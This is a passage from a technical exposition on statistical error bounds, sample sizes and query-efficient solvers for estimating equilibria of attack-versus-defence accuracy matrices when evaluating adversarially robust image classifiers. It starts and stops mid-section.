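This pure equilibrium again exists only if the attacker incurs no penalty for attacking. The attacker keeps shifting features that the classifier ignores, which has no effect on the classifier's output but stops the defender from using those features. If each shift carried even a small penalty, the attacker would stop, the features would become useful again, and the defender would return to them.

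## Error bounds when every payoff is estimated from test samples

The proofs above assume that every payoff is known. In practice, an evaluator estimates each cell from N test inputs, then solves the estimated matrix M̂ as if it were exact to get the plug-in value, v(M̂). Researchers who compute equilibria from simulations of markets or computer networks face the same problem. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys their methods and points out that, besides noisy payoffs and missing strategies, the simulator may be inaccurate. More test inputs reduce only the error from noisy payoffs.

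### From cell errors to equilibrium errors

Let τ be the largest absolute difference between an entry of M̂ and the corresponding true payoff in M. For any mixtures p and q, the expected payoffs pᵀM̂q and pᵀMq differ by at most τ, because they average the entries of the two matrices with the same weights.

The value can't move by more than τ either. A defender's mixture that is optimal for M keeps at least v(M) against every attack in the true matrix, and therefore at least v(M) − τ against every attack in the estimated one. Since v(M̂) is the best guarantee available in M̂, it is at least v(M) − τ. Exchanging the two matrices gives the opposite inequality, so

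|v(M̂) − v(M)| ≤ τ.

If every measurement is too high by τ, the plug-in value is too high by exactly τ.

Now let (p̂, q̂) be an equilibrium of M̂, and write (Mq̂)ᵢ for the payoff of defence i against q̂. Then

(Mq̂)ᵢ ≤ (M̂q̂)ᵢ + τ ≤ p̂ᵀM̂q̂ + τ ≤ p̂ᵀMq̂ + 2τ.

The outer steps replace one matrix with the other, and the middle step holds because no defence beats p̂ in the estimated game. The defender's true regret is therefore at most 2τ. The same argument works for the attacker, so the exploitability of (p̂, q̂) is at most 2τ. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues prove this for any number of players, whether or not the game is zero-sum, in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018).

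In a zero-sum game a slightly stronger bound holds, with the two regrets summing to at most 2τ. No defence keeps more than v(M̂) + τ against q̂, and no attack pushes p̂ below v(M̂) − τ. These limits are 2τ apart, so the duality gap, which is the sum of the two regrets, is at most 2τ.

The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose two defences have true accuracies of 50% and 60% against a single attack, and the evaluator measures both at 55%, so τ is 5 points. If the evaluator picks the weaker defence, the regret is 10 points, or 2τ. For less extreme cases, Lanier and colleagues tighten the bound by weighting each cell's error by how often the opponent plays it.

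*Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald, 2020) also proves the converse, that every exact equilibrium of the true game is a 2τ-equilibrium of the estimated game. A list of all 2τ-equilibria of M̂ therefore includes every true equilibrium. It also includes strategy profiles that are not equilibria of the true game, but none with exploitability above 4τ in that game.

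Other properties of an equilibrium can be much less stable than its payoff. According to *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019), small cell errors do not bound the error in the players' total payoff at the worst equilibrium. That problem does not arise in a zero-sum game, where the total is constant and all equilibria have the same value, but other properties can still change a lot. Suppose two defences have robust accuracies of 50.0% and 50.1% against the only attack, and clean accuracies of 90% and 75%. An error of a tenth of a point can change which defence the solver picks, which changes the clean accuracy by 15 points.

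### How many test inputs are enough

The largest cell error is unknown, but Hoeffding's inequality limits it. For N independent outcomes between 0 and 1, the probability that their average is off by t or more is at most 2exp(−2Nt²). The union bound adds up this probability over all mn cells, so the probability that any cell is off by t or more is at most 2mn exp(−2Nt²). Setting this equal to a chosen failure probability δ gives

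τ ≤ √(ln(2mn/δ) / (2N)) with probability at least 1 − δ.

For the running example, mn = 4. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the logarithm is ln 160 ≈ 5.08, so τ is at most 5.0 points with N = 1,000 and 1.6 points with N = 10,000. Keeping τ the same for a larger matrix takes only slightly more inputs per cell.

| Matrix | Bound on τ, N = 1,000 | Bound on τ, N = 10,000 | N needed for τ ≤ 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
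| 2 × 2 | 5.0 points | 1.6 points | 25,400 |
| 5 × 10 | 6.2 points | 1.9 points | 38,000 |
| 20 × 50 | 7.3 points | 2.3 points | 53,000 |

The number of cells has a small effect because it appears inside a logarithm, but halving τ takes four times as many inputs. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so this method can't bring τ below 1 point for any of these matrices. With 1,000 images, the guarantee on exploitability in the running example is about 10 points, which is too loose to separate most published defences.

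Tuyls and colleagues report similarly weak guarantees. They had 63, 65 and 133 games for the three pairings of three versions of the Go program AlphaGo. They conclude with 78% confidence that every estimated win rate is within 15 percentage points of the true one, so the estimated equilibrium is guaranteed only to within 30 points. Their calculation multiplies the probabilities that each estimate is within 15 points, which requires independent errors. The union bound doesn't require independence and lowers the confidence only to 77%.

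Hoeffding's inequality allows for the highest possible variance in outcomes. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues replace it with a bound that uses the measured variance. When each outcome is either 0 or 1, a cell with accuracy μ has variance μ(1 − μ), which is highest at 50%. If every cell of a 2 × 2 matrix were at 5% or 95%, their bound on τ with N = 10,000 would be about 0.8 points instead of 1.6. But their bound uses the largest variance of any cell, so one cell near 50% removes most of the advantage. In the running example, the 40% cell has a variance of 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25.

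### The plug-in value is biased

Even if every measured cell is correct on average, the value computed from the cells usually isn't. Suppose one defence faces ten attacks, each of which truly leaves it at 50%, so the true value is 50%. With N = 1,000 test samples, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 1.58 points. The plug-in value is the lowest of the ten measurements. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, this minimum is on average 1.54 standard errors below the true value, or about 2.4 points too low.

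With ten equally good defences and one attack, the solver takes the maximum of the ten estimates, so the estimated value is on average 2.4 points too high instead of 2.4 points too low. In either case, testing on 10,000 inputs reduces the bias to about 0.8 points.

The bias is much larger when attacks are nearly tied. If one of the ten attacks is really 5 points stronger than the others, it has the lowest measured accuracy in most samples, and the bias drops to roughly 0.1 points. When both players have several strategies, selecting attacks that look strong by chance lowers the plug-in value and selecting defences that look strong by chance raises it, so the direction of the net bias depends on the matrix.

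In the running example the two effects almost cancel. As long as both players keep mixing, a small error in cell (i, j) changes the value by about pᵢqⱼ times that error. The main effect of the noise is therefore a weighted average of the four cell errors, which is zero in expectation. A second-order expansion with independent noise gives an upward bias of about 0.002 points at N = 1,000. The standard error of the plug-in value is about 0.8 points, much less than the worst-case bound of 5.0 points.

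### When all cells share the same test inputs

Evaluators usually run every attack on the same images, so the errors in different cells are not independent. If the sample contains many easy images, the estimates in most cells will be too high together. The Hoeffding bound still holds, because it requires independence only among the images within a cell, and the union bound does not require independence between cells. The model of Areyan Viqueira and colleagues fits this case, since it uses one set of sampled conditions to estimate every payoff.

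Sharing test images across cells usually reduces the bias. An error that raises every cell equally raises the game's value by the same amount but doesn't change the equilibrium, so only differences between the cells' errors can change which strategy looks best. With ten equally strong attacks whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.75, the downward bias is about 1.2 points, half as large as with independent errors. If all ten attacks fool exactly the same images, there is no bias. This helps with the many variants of PGD in use, because attacks similar enough to be nearly tied are also likely to succeed on the same images.

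On the other hand, shared errors don't average out as well. In the running example with N = 1,000, the standard error of the plug-in value rises from 0.8 points to as much as 1.2 points, reaching the maximum when the same images are hardest in every cell. Using fresh images for each cell would avoid this but make comparisons between defences noisier. An evaluator who keeps the result for each image can estimate the standard error directly. For fixed mixtures p and q, summing pᵢqⱼsᵢⱼ(x) over the cells gives one number per image, where sᵢⱼ(x) is again 1 if defence i handles image x correctly under attack j. The spread of these numbers includes the effect of all correlations between cells.

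### An interval from a split sample

The bias arises because the same data both choose the mixtures and score them. An evaluator can avoid this by keeping some of the test inputs for scoring only:

1. Before looking at any results, divide the test inputs at random into two halves.
2. Estimate the matrix on one half and solve it for the mixtures p̂ and q̂.
3. On the other half, measure the accuracy of p̂ against each attack, and take the lowest.
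4. On the same half, measure each defence's accuracy against q̂, and take the highest.
5. Subtract a margin from the lowest accuracy and add it to the highest, where the margin is √(ln((m + n)/δ) / (2N₂)) and N₂ is the number of inputs in the scoring half.

The resulting interval contains v(M) with probability at least 1 − δ. As with the coin tosses in the first section, the value lies between the payoff p̂ guarantees and the payoff q̂ allows. Neither mixture was chosen using the scoring half, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each of the n columns and m rows. The union bound therefore covers m + n one-sided errors instead of 2mn.

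Suppose the running example has 10,000 test inputs. On the first 5,000, D1's estimated accuracy is 20.6% against A1 and 69.4% against A2, and D2's is 79.5% and 40.8%. Solving the game with these estimates gives a defence mix p̂ that uses D1 with probability 0.442 and an attack mix q̂ that uses A1 with probability 0.327. On the other 5,000, the estimates are 19.7% and 70.5% for D1 and 80.4% and 39.5% for D2. With these second estimates, p̂ has an accuracy of 53.6% against A1 and 53.2% against A2, while D1 and D2 have accuracies of 53.9% and 52.9% against q̂. The lower of the first pair and the higher of the second give an interval for the game's value of 53.2% to 53.9%, which widens to 51.1% to 56.0% after adding the margin of 2.1 points on each side.

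The plug-in value from all 10,000 inputs is 53.4%, and the worst-case bound puts the true value within 1.6 points of it. That interval is narrower than the split-sample one. With Hoeffding margins and an equal split, this holds for every matrix size, because halving the data widens the margin more than a union bound over fewer terms narrows it.

Splitting also gives an interval whose lower end is on average at or below the true value, and whose upper end is on average at or above it, even without a margin. Taking the lowest column on the scoring half still biases the lower end downward, but this only makes the lower bound more conservative. Scoring also takes less computation, because it needs only the rows that p̂ plays and the columns that q̂ plays. In a 20 × 50 matrix with three strategies in each support, that is about a fifth of the cells, so the evaluator can use more inputs for each.

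Since the mixtures are fixed before scoring, an evaluator can also use ordinary standard errors, which reduce the margin in this example to at most about 1.3 points. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues caution against relying on the normal approximation in estimated games, because it has no finite-sample guarantee and its small errors can add up over many comparisons. The approximation is safer for a few fixed mixtures scored on 5,000 images than for a thousand cells with a hundred readings each.

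The evaluator should split the data only once, because trying several random splits and reporting the most favourable interval would bring back the bias that the method is meant to remove.

### Sampling in rounds and dropping weak strategies

Equal sampling spends as much on a hopeless attack as on one that decides the equilibrium. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues' alternative, progressive sampling with pruning, works in rounds. The evaluator fixes in advance an increasing list of sample sizes and a failure probability for each round, which together add up to at most δ. Each round has three steps:

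1. Sample the remaining cells and compute a bound τₜ on their errors.
2. Stop if τₜ is small enough or the list of sample sizes has run out.
3. Otherwise, drop every strategy that another strategy of the same player beats by at least 2τₜ in every remaining cell, and repeat this until no more can go.

The threshold is 2τₜ because each of the two payoffs being compared may be off by τₜ. The evaluator must divide δ among the rounds because each additional check of the results is another chance to be misled.

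The weak attack A3 from the first section, which leaves both defences at 90% accuracy, shows how this works. Accuracy under A2 is 20 points lower for D1 and 50 points lower for D2, so A3 is eliminated once τₜ falls to about 10 points. With six cells and δ = 0.05 divided equally among four rounds, this takes roughly 340 inputs per cell. All later evaluations can use A1 and A2.

The pruning rule compares only pure strategies, so it can miss some useless ones. Suppose a new defence D3 keeps 30% against A1 and 60% against A2. It has no place in the equilibrium, because it keeps only 50% against the attacker's optimal mixture, while D1 and D2 keep 53.3%. Yet neither D1 nor D2 dominates D3, because D1 is worse against A1 and D2 is worse against A2. A mixture of three parts D1 to one part D2 does dominate it, keeping 35% against A1 and 62.5% against A2. A linear program could also check for domination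 by mixtures.

When the procedure stops after round t, every remaining cell is accurate to within τₜ with probability at least 1 − δ. Each true equilibrium is then a 2τₜ-equilibrium of the estimated matrix, and every 2τₜ-equilibrium of the estimated matrix has exploitability at most 4τₜ in the true game. If the list of sample sizes is finite, the budget may run out before τₜ reaches the target. Doubling the sample size indefinitely, with failure probabilities that shrink geometrically, guarantees that τₜ eventually reaches the target.

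Areyan Viqueira and colleagues also describe a case in which pruning with the variance-sensitive bound provably needs fewer samples than equal sampling. The payoffs must have little noise at the equilibria, and everywhere else their variance must be at most half the square of the regret. Robust accuracy often fails the second condition. At 50% accuracy the variance is 0.25, so the regret would have to be at least 71 percentage points, but neither player can gain more than 50 points by switching strategy.

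Pruning works poorly when many payoffs are nearly equal or when there are few strategies to drop. In the simulations reported with the method, it usually saved samples in large games but sometimes required extra samples in small ones. An attack matrix full of PGD variants is a difficult case, because pruning can't use one near-copy to rule out another.

### Why some matrices need fewer samples

Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games*, study how many samples are needed for a particular matrix rather than for the worst matrix of its size. They mainly consider n × 2 games, such as n defences against two attacks. Finding an ε-equilibrium, where ε is the desired accuracy, takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε² in the worst case, but far fewer for many matrices. Solving the matrix of sample averages achieves the worst-case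 rate up to logarithmic factors.

Their analysis distinguishes finding an ε-equilibrium from finding an "ε-good" pair of mixtures. An ε-good pair only needs an expected payoff within ε of the game's value, so one player could still gain a lot by switching. For example, the coin-tossing players in the first section have an expected accuracy of 52.5%, only 0.8 points from the value, but the defender's regret is 7.5 points.

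For a 2 × 2 matrix, let K = M₁₁ − M₁₂ − M₂₁ + M₂₂. If both players mix in the only equilibrium, with probabilities p for D1 and q for A1, then any other probabilities p̂ and q̂ give a payoff that differs from the value by exactly

(p̂ − p)(q̂ − q)K.

For the coin tosses, the difference in payoff is (1/18)(1/6)(−0.9), or −0.8 percentage points. After T readings of each cell, the error in each probability is about 1/(|K|√T), so the difference in payoff is about 1/(|K|T). A player's regret depends on one of these errors rather than their product, so it falls only as 1/√T.

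The number of samples also depends on Δ, the smallest gap between two cells in the same row or column. It takes about 1/Δ² samples to tell which of the two cells is larger, and so to rule out a pure equilibrium. In the running example, |K| is 0.9 and Δ is 0.3, the difference between 70% and 40%. For ε = 1 percentage point, ignoring constants and logarithms, Maiti and colleagues' formulas give about 110 samples for an ε-good pair and 2,000 for an ε-equilibrium, compared with 10,000 from the worst-case rate. Maiti and colleagues also prove lower bounds of the same order, so no sampling method could do much better.

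The figure of 110 applies to finding good mixtures, not to estimating the game's value. Even an evaluator who knew the equilibrium would still have to estimate its accuracy from noisy outcomes. In the running example, with independent noise, estimating the value to within 1 point at 95% confidence takes about 2,300 readings of each cell.

With more than two defences, the evaluator must also identify which are in the support. The difficulty depends on how far the best excluded defence falls short of the game's value against the attacker's optimal mixture. D3 falls short by 3.3 points. Maiti and colleagues multiply this by a factor that allows for the differences between the columns, which here is 0.75, giving a gap of 2.5 points. Identifying the support therefore takes about 1/0.025² = 1,600 readings of each cell, again ignoring constants. A defence that falls short by much less than ε never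 has to be excluded, because playing it by mistake would lower the defender's payoff by less than ε, so the worst-case rate remains an upper limit.

A matrix is therefore easy to solve when it has a clear support and large gaps between its cells. Exact ties are the hardest case because they make Δ zero and bring back the worst-case rate. A benchmark with many copies of the same defence can thus be hard to solve precisely, even though the copies don't change its value. Maiti and colleagues leave a full characterisation of games with at least three strategies on both sides to future work.

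### Inference for the value when sampling is adaptive

Adaptive sampling complicates confidence intervals, because the readings so far determine which cell the evaluator reads next. Xiang, Wang and Cai (2026), in *Policy Optimization and Statistical Inference for Online Contextual Matrix Games*, study this problem for two players who play repeatedly and, in each round, observe one noisy payoff for the strategies they played. In every round their algorithm solves the current estimated matrix, slightly modified so that it has a unique equilibrium. It mostly plays near that equilibrium but gives every cell some probability of being played.

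If the true equilibrium is unique and the sampling probabilities converge, the error in each estimated cell is approximately normal. Its variance after t rounds is the variance of one reading divided by the product of t and the cell's long-run sampling probability. In large samples, adaptive sampling therefore estimates each cell as accurately as if the evaluator had fixed the cell's share of the readings in advance.

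For the value itself, Xiang and colleagues average a "doubly robust" estimate over the rounds. Each round starts with the payoff x̂ᵀÂŷ that the current estimated matrix Â predicts for the current mixtures x̂ and ŷ. If the algorithm then reads cell (i, j) with probability πᵢⱼ and observes the outcome r, it adds the correction

(x̂ᵢŷⱼ/πᵢⱼ)(r − Âᵢⱼ).

Suppose the mixtures would play a cell 10% of the time but the algorithm samples it only 5% of the time. If the estimated matrix Â predicts a payoff of 0.4 for that cell and the outcome is 1, the correction is (0.10 / 0.05) × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2. Averaged over the possible samples, the corrections exactly cancel the errors in Â, so the corrected estimate equals the true payoff of the current mixtures. The method resembles sample splitting because the mixtures come from earlier rounds and the new outcome is used only to score them.

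The error of the averaged estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds. Xiang and colleagues suggest computing a confidence interval with the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on resampled data, but the rate alone doesn't prove that this interval has the right coverage. Their proof of the rate requires a unique equilibrium and a margin condition meant to exclude cases in which a tiny change in the payoffs alters the equilibrium's support. A matrix with several near-copies of one attack may violate both assumptions. The split-sample interval is wider but needs neither assumption, so it is safer for such a matrix.

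## Guarantees of fast solvers that read only part of the matrix

So far the evaluator has measured the matrix before solving it. An iterative solver can do both at once. It keeps a provisional mixture for each player and uses these mixtures to choose which cells to read next, so cells that hardly matter for the equilibrium may get few readings or none. The number of readings this avoids depends on what a query returns. In some of the theorems below, a query returns the exact payoff of a cell. In others, it returns one noisy outcome, such as whether a defence handled one attacked image.

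### Fictitious play

George Brown introduced fictitious play, the oldest of these methods, in 1949. In every round, each player picks the pure strategy that does best against the opponent's average play so far. To find it, the solver keeps a running total of each defence's payoffs against the attacks already played, and of each attack's payoffs against the defences already played. Each round therefore reads one column and one row. The solver never reads the cell for a defence and an attack if neither is ever picked.

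Suppose the players in the running example start with D1 and A1. The defender switches to D2 in round 2, because D2 keeps 80% against A1. The attacker switches to A2 in round 4, once D2 has made up two thirds of the defender's play. The defender stays with D2 through round 10, by which time A2 has appeared more than twice as often as A1. Over those ten rounds, the defender has played D1 10% of the time and the attacker has played A1 30% of the time, and the duality gap is 12 percentage points. The defender then returns to D1, and the cycle continues as the shares of D1 and A1 slowly approach 4/9 and 1/3.

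Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play converges in every zero-sum game, but the proven rates are poor. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games* (Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright, 2024) reviews the history. A bound from 1958 shows that the error after t rounds is at most of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)) for an m × n matrix. The exponent is −1/2 for a 2 × 2 matrix but only −1/18 for a 10 × 10 matrix. At that rate, reducing the error to 0.05 takes about 20¹⁸ rounds, or 2.6 × 10²³, ignoring constants. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the exponent is −1/2 for every matrix, but counterexamples show that this fails for general tie-breaking rules, which determine what a player does when two strategies look equally good.

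The abrupt switches cause part of the trouble, and smoothing them gives a much better bound. Faizal and colleagues let each player move part of the way towards a softmax response, which weights strategy i in proportion to exp(payoff of i / temperature). If the temperature is at most ε/(2 ln k), where k is the larger number of strategies, the smoothing adds at most ε to the duality gap. With ten strategies and ε = 0.05, a defence whose payoff is 0.05 below the best one's gets a hundredth of the best one's weight at the highest such temperature. The method needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds, but each round uses every strategy's payoff against the opponent's whole mixture, whereas fictitious play reads only one row and one column.

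### Multiplicative weights

Multiplicative weights, also called Hedge, applies a similar softmax to the running totals. Its guarantee has a short proof. Let all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, give every defence a weight wᵢ = 1 and every attack a weight uⱼ = 1, and choose a step size η > 0. In round t, each player's mixture, pₜ or qₜ, is proportional to that player's weights. The solver then updates

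wᵢ ← wᵢ exp(η(Mqₜ)ᵢ) for every defence i,

uⱼ ← uⱼ exp(−η(pₜᵀM)ⱼ) for every attack j.

Defences gain weight when they keep accuracy high against the current attacks, and attacks lose less weight the lower they push accuracy. In the running example, both players start with an even mix. D1 keeps 45% accuracy against the attacker's mix and D2 keeps 60%, so with η = 0.1 the probability of D1 falls from 50% to 49.6%. A1 reduces the defender's average accuracy to 50% and A2 reduces it to 55%, so the probability of A1 rises to 50.1%, further from its optimal value of 1/3. The probability of A1 starts to fall only once the probability of D1 drops below 4/9, because A2 is then the stronger attack.

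The proof follows the total of the defender's weights. Write gₜ(i) = (Mqₜ)ᵢ for the payoff of defence i in round t, and aₜ = pₜᵀMqₜ for the payoff the defender actually gets. The total starts at m, and round t multiplies it by the weighted average of exp(ηgₜ(i)) under pₜ. Hoeffding's lemma bounds such an average for any quantity between 0 and 1:

Σᵢ pₜ(i) exp(ηgₜ(i)) ≤ exp(ηaₜ + η²/8).

After T rounds the total is therefore at most m exp(ηΣₜaₜ + η²T/8). It is also at least as large as the weight of any single defence, exp(ηΣₜgₜ(i)). Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives, for every defence i,

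Σₜ gₜ(i) − Σₜ aₜ ≤ (ln m)/η + ηT/8.

The left side is how much more the defender would have earned by playing defence i throughout. Its maximum over i is the defender's external regret for the run. The right side is smallest at η = √(8 ln m / T), where it equals √(T ln m / 2). The same argument applied to the attacker, whose gain is 1 minus the accuracy, gives, for every attack j,

Σₜ aₜ − Σₜ (pₜᵀM)ⱼ ≤ √(T ln n / 2).

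These two bounds turn into a duality gap because payoffs are linear in the mixtures. Let p̄ and q̄ be the averages of the players' mixtures over the T rounds. The average of gₜ(i) is then (Mq̄)ᵢ, and the average of (pₜᵀM)ⱼ is (p̄ᵀM)ⱼ. Dividing both bounds by T and adding them cancels the average of aₜ, which leaves

max over i of (Mq̄)ᵢ − min over j of (p̄ᵀM)ⱼ ≤ √(ln m / (2T)) + √(ln n / (2T)).

The left side is the duality gap of p̄ and q̄. The result applies to these averages, not to the last pair of mixtures, which may still be cycling around the equilibrium.

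For a k × k matrix the bound simplifies to √(2 ln k / T), so reaching a gap of ε takes 2 ln k / ε² rounds. With k = 10 and ε = 0.05 this is about 1,850 rounds, and the best step size is 2ε, or 0.1. The running example needs 555 rounds. The number of strategies has little effect on the number of rounds because it appears only inside a logarithm.

The error of a solver that controls both players can shrink faster than 1/√T. *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff, 2023) cites a method whose error shrinks at the rate (log T)/T when both players use it.

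None of this reduces the number of payoffs that must be measured yet. Every attack keeps a positive probability, so computing (Mqₜ)ᵢ exactly requires every entry in row i. The first round therefore needs all 100 cells of a 10 × 10 matrix, and a linear program can already solve the game exactly with those 100 payoffs.

### One random row and column per round

The solver can estimate expected payoffs by sampling instead of computing them exactly. In each round, it draws an attack j from qₜ and a defence i from pₜ, then uses column j as an estimate of Mqₜ and row i as an estimate of pₜᵀM. The estimate for defence l is unbiased because attack j is drawn with probability qₜ(j), so the expected value of Mₗⱼ is (Mqₜ)ₗ. Grigoriadis and Khachiyan published a method of this kind in 1995. In *Finding Approximate Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games via Payoff Queries*, Fearnley and Savani (2013) report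 a later bound by Goldberg and Roth, who showed that a randomised algorithm can find an ε-equilibrium of a k × k zero-sum game with on the order of k log k / ε² payoff queries. This is equivalent to roughly log k / ε² rounds of 2k queries each.

The readings needn't be exact payoffs either. The solver can replace Mₗⱼ with a single outcome rₜ(l), which is 1 if defence l handles one randomly drawn test image under attack j and 0 if it fails. The proof requires only that the reading has expectation (Mqₜ)ₗ and lies between 0 and 1, and rₜ(l) meets both conditions. A solver that reads one image per cell therefore has the same worst-case bound as one that reads each cell exactly.

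The price is an extra error term. The regret bound above holds for the outcomes the solver saw, and the players' true regrets may be larger. For defence i, the difference in round t is

[gₜ(i) − Σₗ pₜ(l)gₜ(l)] − [rₜ(i) − Σₗ pₜ(l)rₜ(l)].

This has mean zero given everything that happened before round t, and it varies within an interval of width 2. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to sums whose terms depend on earlier ones in this way, limits its average over T rounds. A union bound over all m + n strategies then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

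duality gap ≤ √(ln m / (2T)) + √(ln n / (2T)) + 2√(2 ln((m + n)/δ) / T).

The last term is the larger one. For a 10 × 10 matrix at 95% confidence, it raises the number of rounds needed for a gap of 0.05 from about 1,850 to about 32,900.

At realistic sizes, the order of magnitude k log k / ε² can overstate or understate the savings, depending on what a query returns. With k = 100 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants, it comes to about 184,000 queries, but the matrix has only 10,000 cells. If a query returns a whole cell exactly, reading the full matrix takes fewer queries and leaves no error. Even ignoring constants, k has to exceed roughly 3,200 at this ε before k log k / ε² drops below k². If a query is one test image, 184,000 queries is far fewer than the 100 million needed to measure every cell on 10,000 images.

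The difference between the methods is smaller once the constants are restored. The table below compares the bound just derived with the plug-in method, which measures all cells equally and needs every cell's error to be at most 2.5 points to guarantee a duality gap of at most 5 points. Both outcome columns are for 95% confidence.

| Matrix | Cells | k ln k / ε² | Outcomes, sampled solver | Outcomes, plug-in method |
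|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 9,200 | 658,000 | 664,000 |
| 100 × 100 | 10,000 | 184,000 | 10 million | 103 million |
| 1,000 × 1,000 | 1 million | 2.8 million | 134 million | 14 billion |

The two methods take the same amount of work on a 10 × 10 matrix, and beyond that size the sampled solver's advantage grows almost in proportion to k. Most measured attack-defence matrices are much closer in size to the first row of the table than to the last.

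Two practical matters reduce the advantage further, and the first is the size of the test set. The 2k outcomes of one round may share an image, but the bound assumes a fresh image in every round, so the 100 × 100 matrix needs about 50,000 images, while CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images. An evaluator who draws from them repeatedly gets a guarantee about the matrix measured on the whole test set. By the 2τ bound, the difference between that matrix and the true one can add as much as 5.1 points to the error.

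The other is the computation that the attacks require. Computing a perturbation usually takes many gradient steps, whereas classifying the result takes a single pass through the network. If each attack in the table aims at a fixed target, the evaluator can compute its perturbation once per image and show it to all 100 defences. Measuring the full matrix then takes about a million perturbations (100 attacks on roughly 10,300 images). The sampled solver reads a row in every round, which requires all 100 attacks on that round's image, so its 50,000 rounds take five million perturbations, five times as many as the full matrix. The tenfold saving in the table holds only if the attacker recomputes the perturbation for every defence, as in a leaderboard that runs the same algorithm on each model.

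A solver could also read just one cell per round. Faizal and colleagues study players who see only the payoff of the strategy they just played. To keep the estimates unbiased, the learner divides each correction by the probability of playing that strategy, so a strategy played 1% of the time gets corrections a hundred times larger. The variance grows without bound as probabilities approach zero. Their proof controls it without forcing the players to explore, but the guarantee requires on the order of (1/ε)⁸ rounds or slightly more, which is about 26 billion for ε = 0.05.

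### Lower bounds for deterministic algorithms

The random draws in the sampled solver are essential. Fearnley and Savani prove that a deterministic algorithm with exact queries needs on the order of k² queries to reach any fixed exploitability below 1/2, even when every payoff is 0 or 1. Allowing an exploitability of exactly 1/2 reduces this to 2k − 1 queries, but an error of 50 percentage points is too large for comparing defences.

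Their proof hides an attack that breaks every defence. An adversary answers the algorithm's queries and fills in the matrix as it goes, for some constant c between 0 and 1:

1. The first ck queries in any column get the answer 0, meaning that the attack succeeds.
2. Later queries in that column get the answer 1.
3. When the algorithm stops, the adversary picks a column with fewer than ck queries to which the algorithm's attack mixture q̂ gives little probability, and sets all its cells to 0.
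4. The adversary sets every other unread cell to 1.

If the algorithm makes fewer than ck²/2 queries, at least half of the columns receive fewer than ck queries each, so q̂ gives at least one of these columns a probability of at most 2/k. That column becomes the hidden attack, which reduces every defence to 0. In every other column, at most a fraction c of the cells are 0, so a defender who picks a row uniformly at random scores at least 1 − c − 2/k against q̂. The duality gap is therefore at least 1 − c − 2/k, and the exploitability is at least half of that. For a 100 × 100 matrix, a deterministic algorithm that reads fewer than 4,350 cells can end with an exploitability above five points.

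The adversary can work this way because it can predict which cells a deterministic algorithm will read, but it can't predict random draws. Fictitious play with a fixed tie-breaking rule and exact payoffs is deterministic, so the bound applies to it, even if it reads few cells on easier matrices. Real attack matrices weren't built to defeat a particular order of measurement, but one strong attack among many weak ones is what an evaluator hopes to find, and reading only a few rows of each column is a risky way to look for it.

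Randomness doesn't help at very high precision. Fearnley and Savani also show that randomised algorithms need on the order of k² queries to reach an exploitability of 1/(6k), which is a sixth of a percentage point when k = 100. Any general method for finding exact equilibria must therefore read a constant fraction of the matrix in the worst case.

They also treat a stricter kind of approximate equilibrium, in which every strategy with positive probability must be within ε of the best reply. An ordinary ε-equilibrium may put a little probability on a terrible strategy, which is a problem for an evaluator who wants to use it to identify the important attacks. Finding the stricter kind takes on the order of k log k / ε⁴ queries in zero-sum games. For k = 100 and ε = 0.05 this is about 74 million, 400 times as many as for an ordinary ε-equilibrium.

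### Exact equilibria with small supports

The lower bounds come from matrices built to be difficult, but many matrices have equilibria with only a few strategies. *Query-Efficient Algorithm to Find all Nash Equilibria* (Maiti, Boczar and colleagues, 2023) measures difficulty by s, the number of defences or of attacks that appear in at least one equilibrium, whichever is larger. A cell can influence the equilibria only if its defence or its attack appears in at least one of them. If three defences and three attacks do so in a 100 × 100 matrix, only 591 of the 10,000 cells matter, though nobody knows beforehand which ones.

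The easiest case is a matrix with a strict saddle point, a cell that is lower than every other cell in its row and higher than every other cell in its column. Both players then use pure strategies, and a deterministic algorithm by Bienstock and colleagues finds the cell with a number of queries proportional to k. This doesn't contradict the k² lower bound, because the algorithm may assume that a strict saddle point exists.

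Maiti, Boczar and colleagues reduce the general case to this one using a huge hypothetical table, with a row for every possible set of defences of the right size and a column for every such set of attacks. Each entry is the value of the small game between the two sets. If the set of defences contains an optimal mixture, no set of attacks can push the entry below v(M), and if the set of attacks contains one, no set of defences can raise the entry above v(M). The entry where both sets contain optimal mixtures is therefore the lowest in its row and the highest in its column, and a small correction for ties makes both strict. The algorithm never builds the table. Each row of the table depends on only a few rows of the original matrix, and a randomised search finds the saddle point after looking at few rows and columns.

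With probability at least 1 − δ, this algorithm finds every equilibrium with on the order of k s⁵ log k log(k/δ) queries. Some matrices provably require at least (k − 1)(s + 1)/2 queries in expectation, so the factor of k is necessary, but the factor of s⁵ may not be. For k = 100 and s = 3, the lower bound is 198 queries. The upper bound exceeds the matrix's 10,000 cells even before the logarithms are included, so it doesn't guarantee any saving at this size. Even with s = 2 and constants ignored, k must reach about 7,000 before the upper bound falls below the number of cells.

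The method also requires exact payoffs. An evaluator can get these only by treating the test set as the whole population and running deterministic attacks on all of it. If the matrix entries are noisy, no finite number of readings can identify an exact equilibrium with certainty, and the sample sizes in the previous section apply instead.

### Regret during play and the quality of the final estimate

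Much of the recent theory assumes bandit feedback, in which each round reveals only one noisy payoff for the pair just played. The newest results bound different quantities, and an evaluator can't use all of them.

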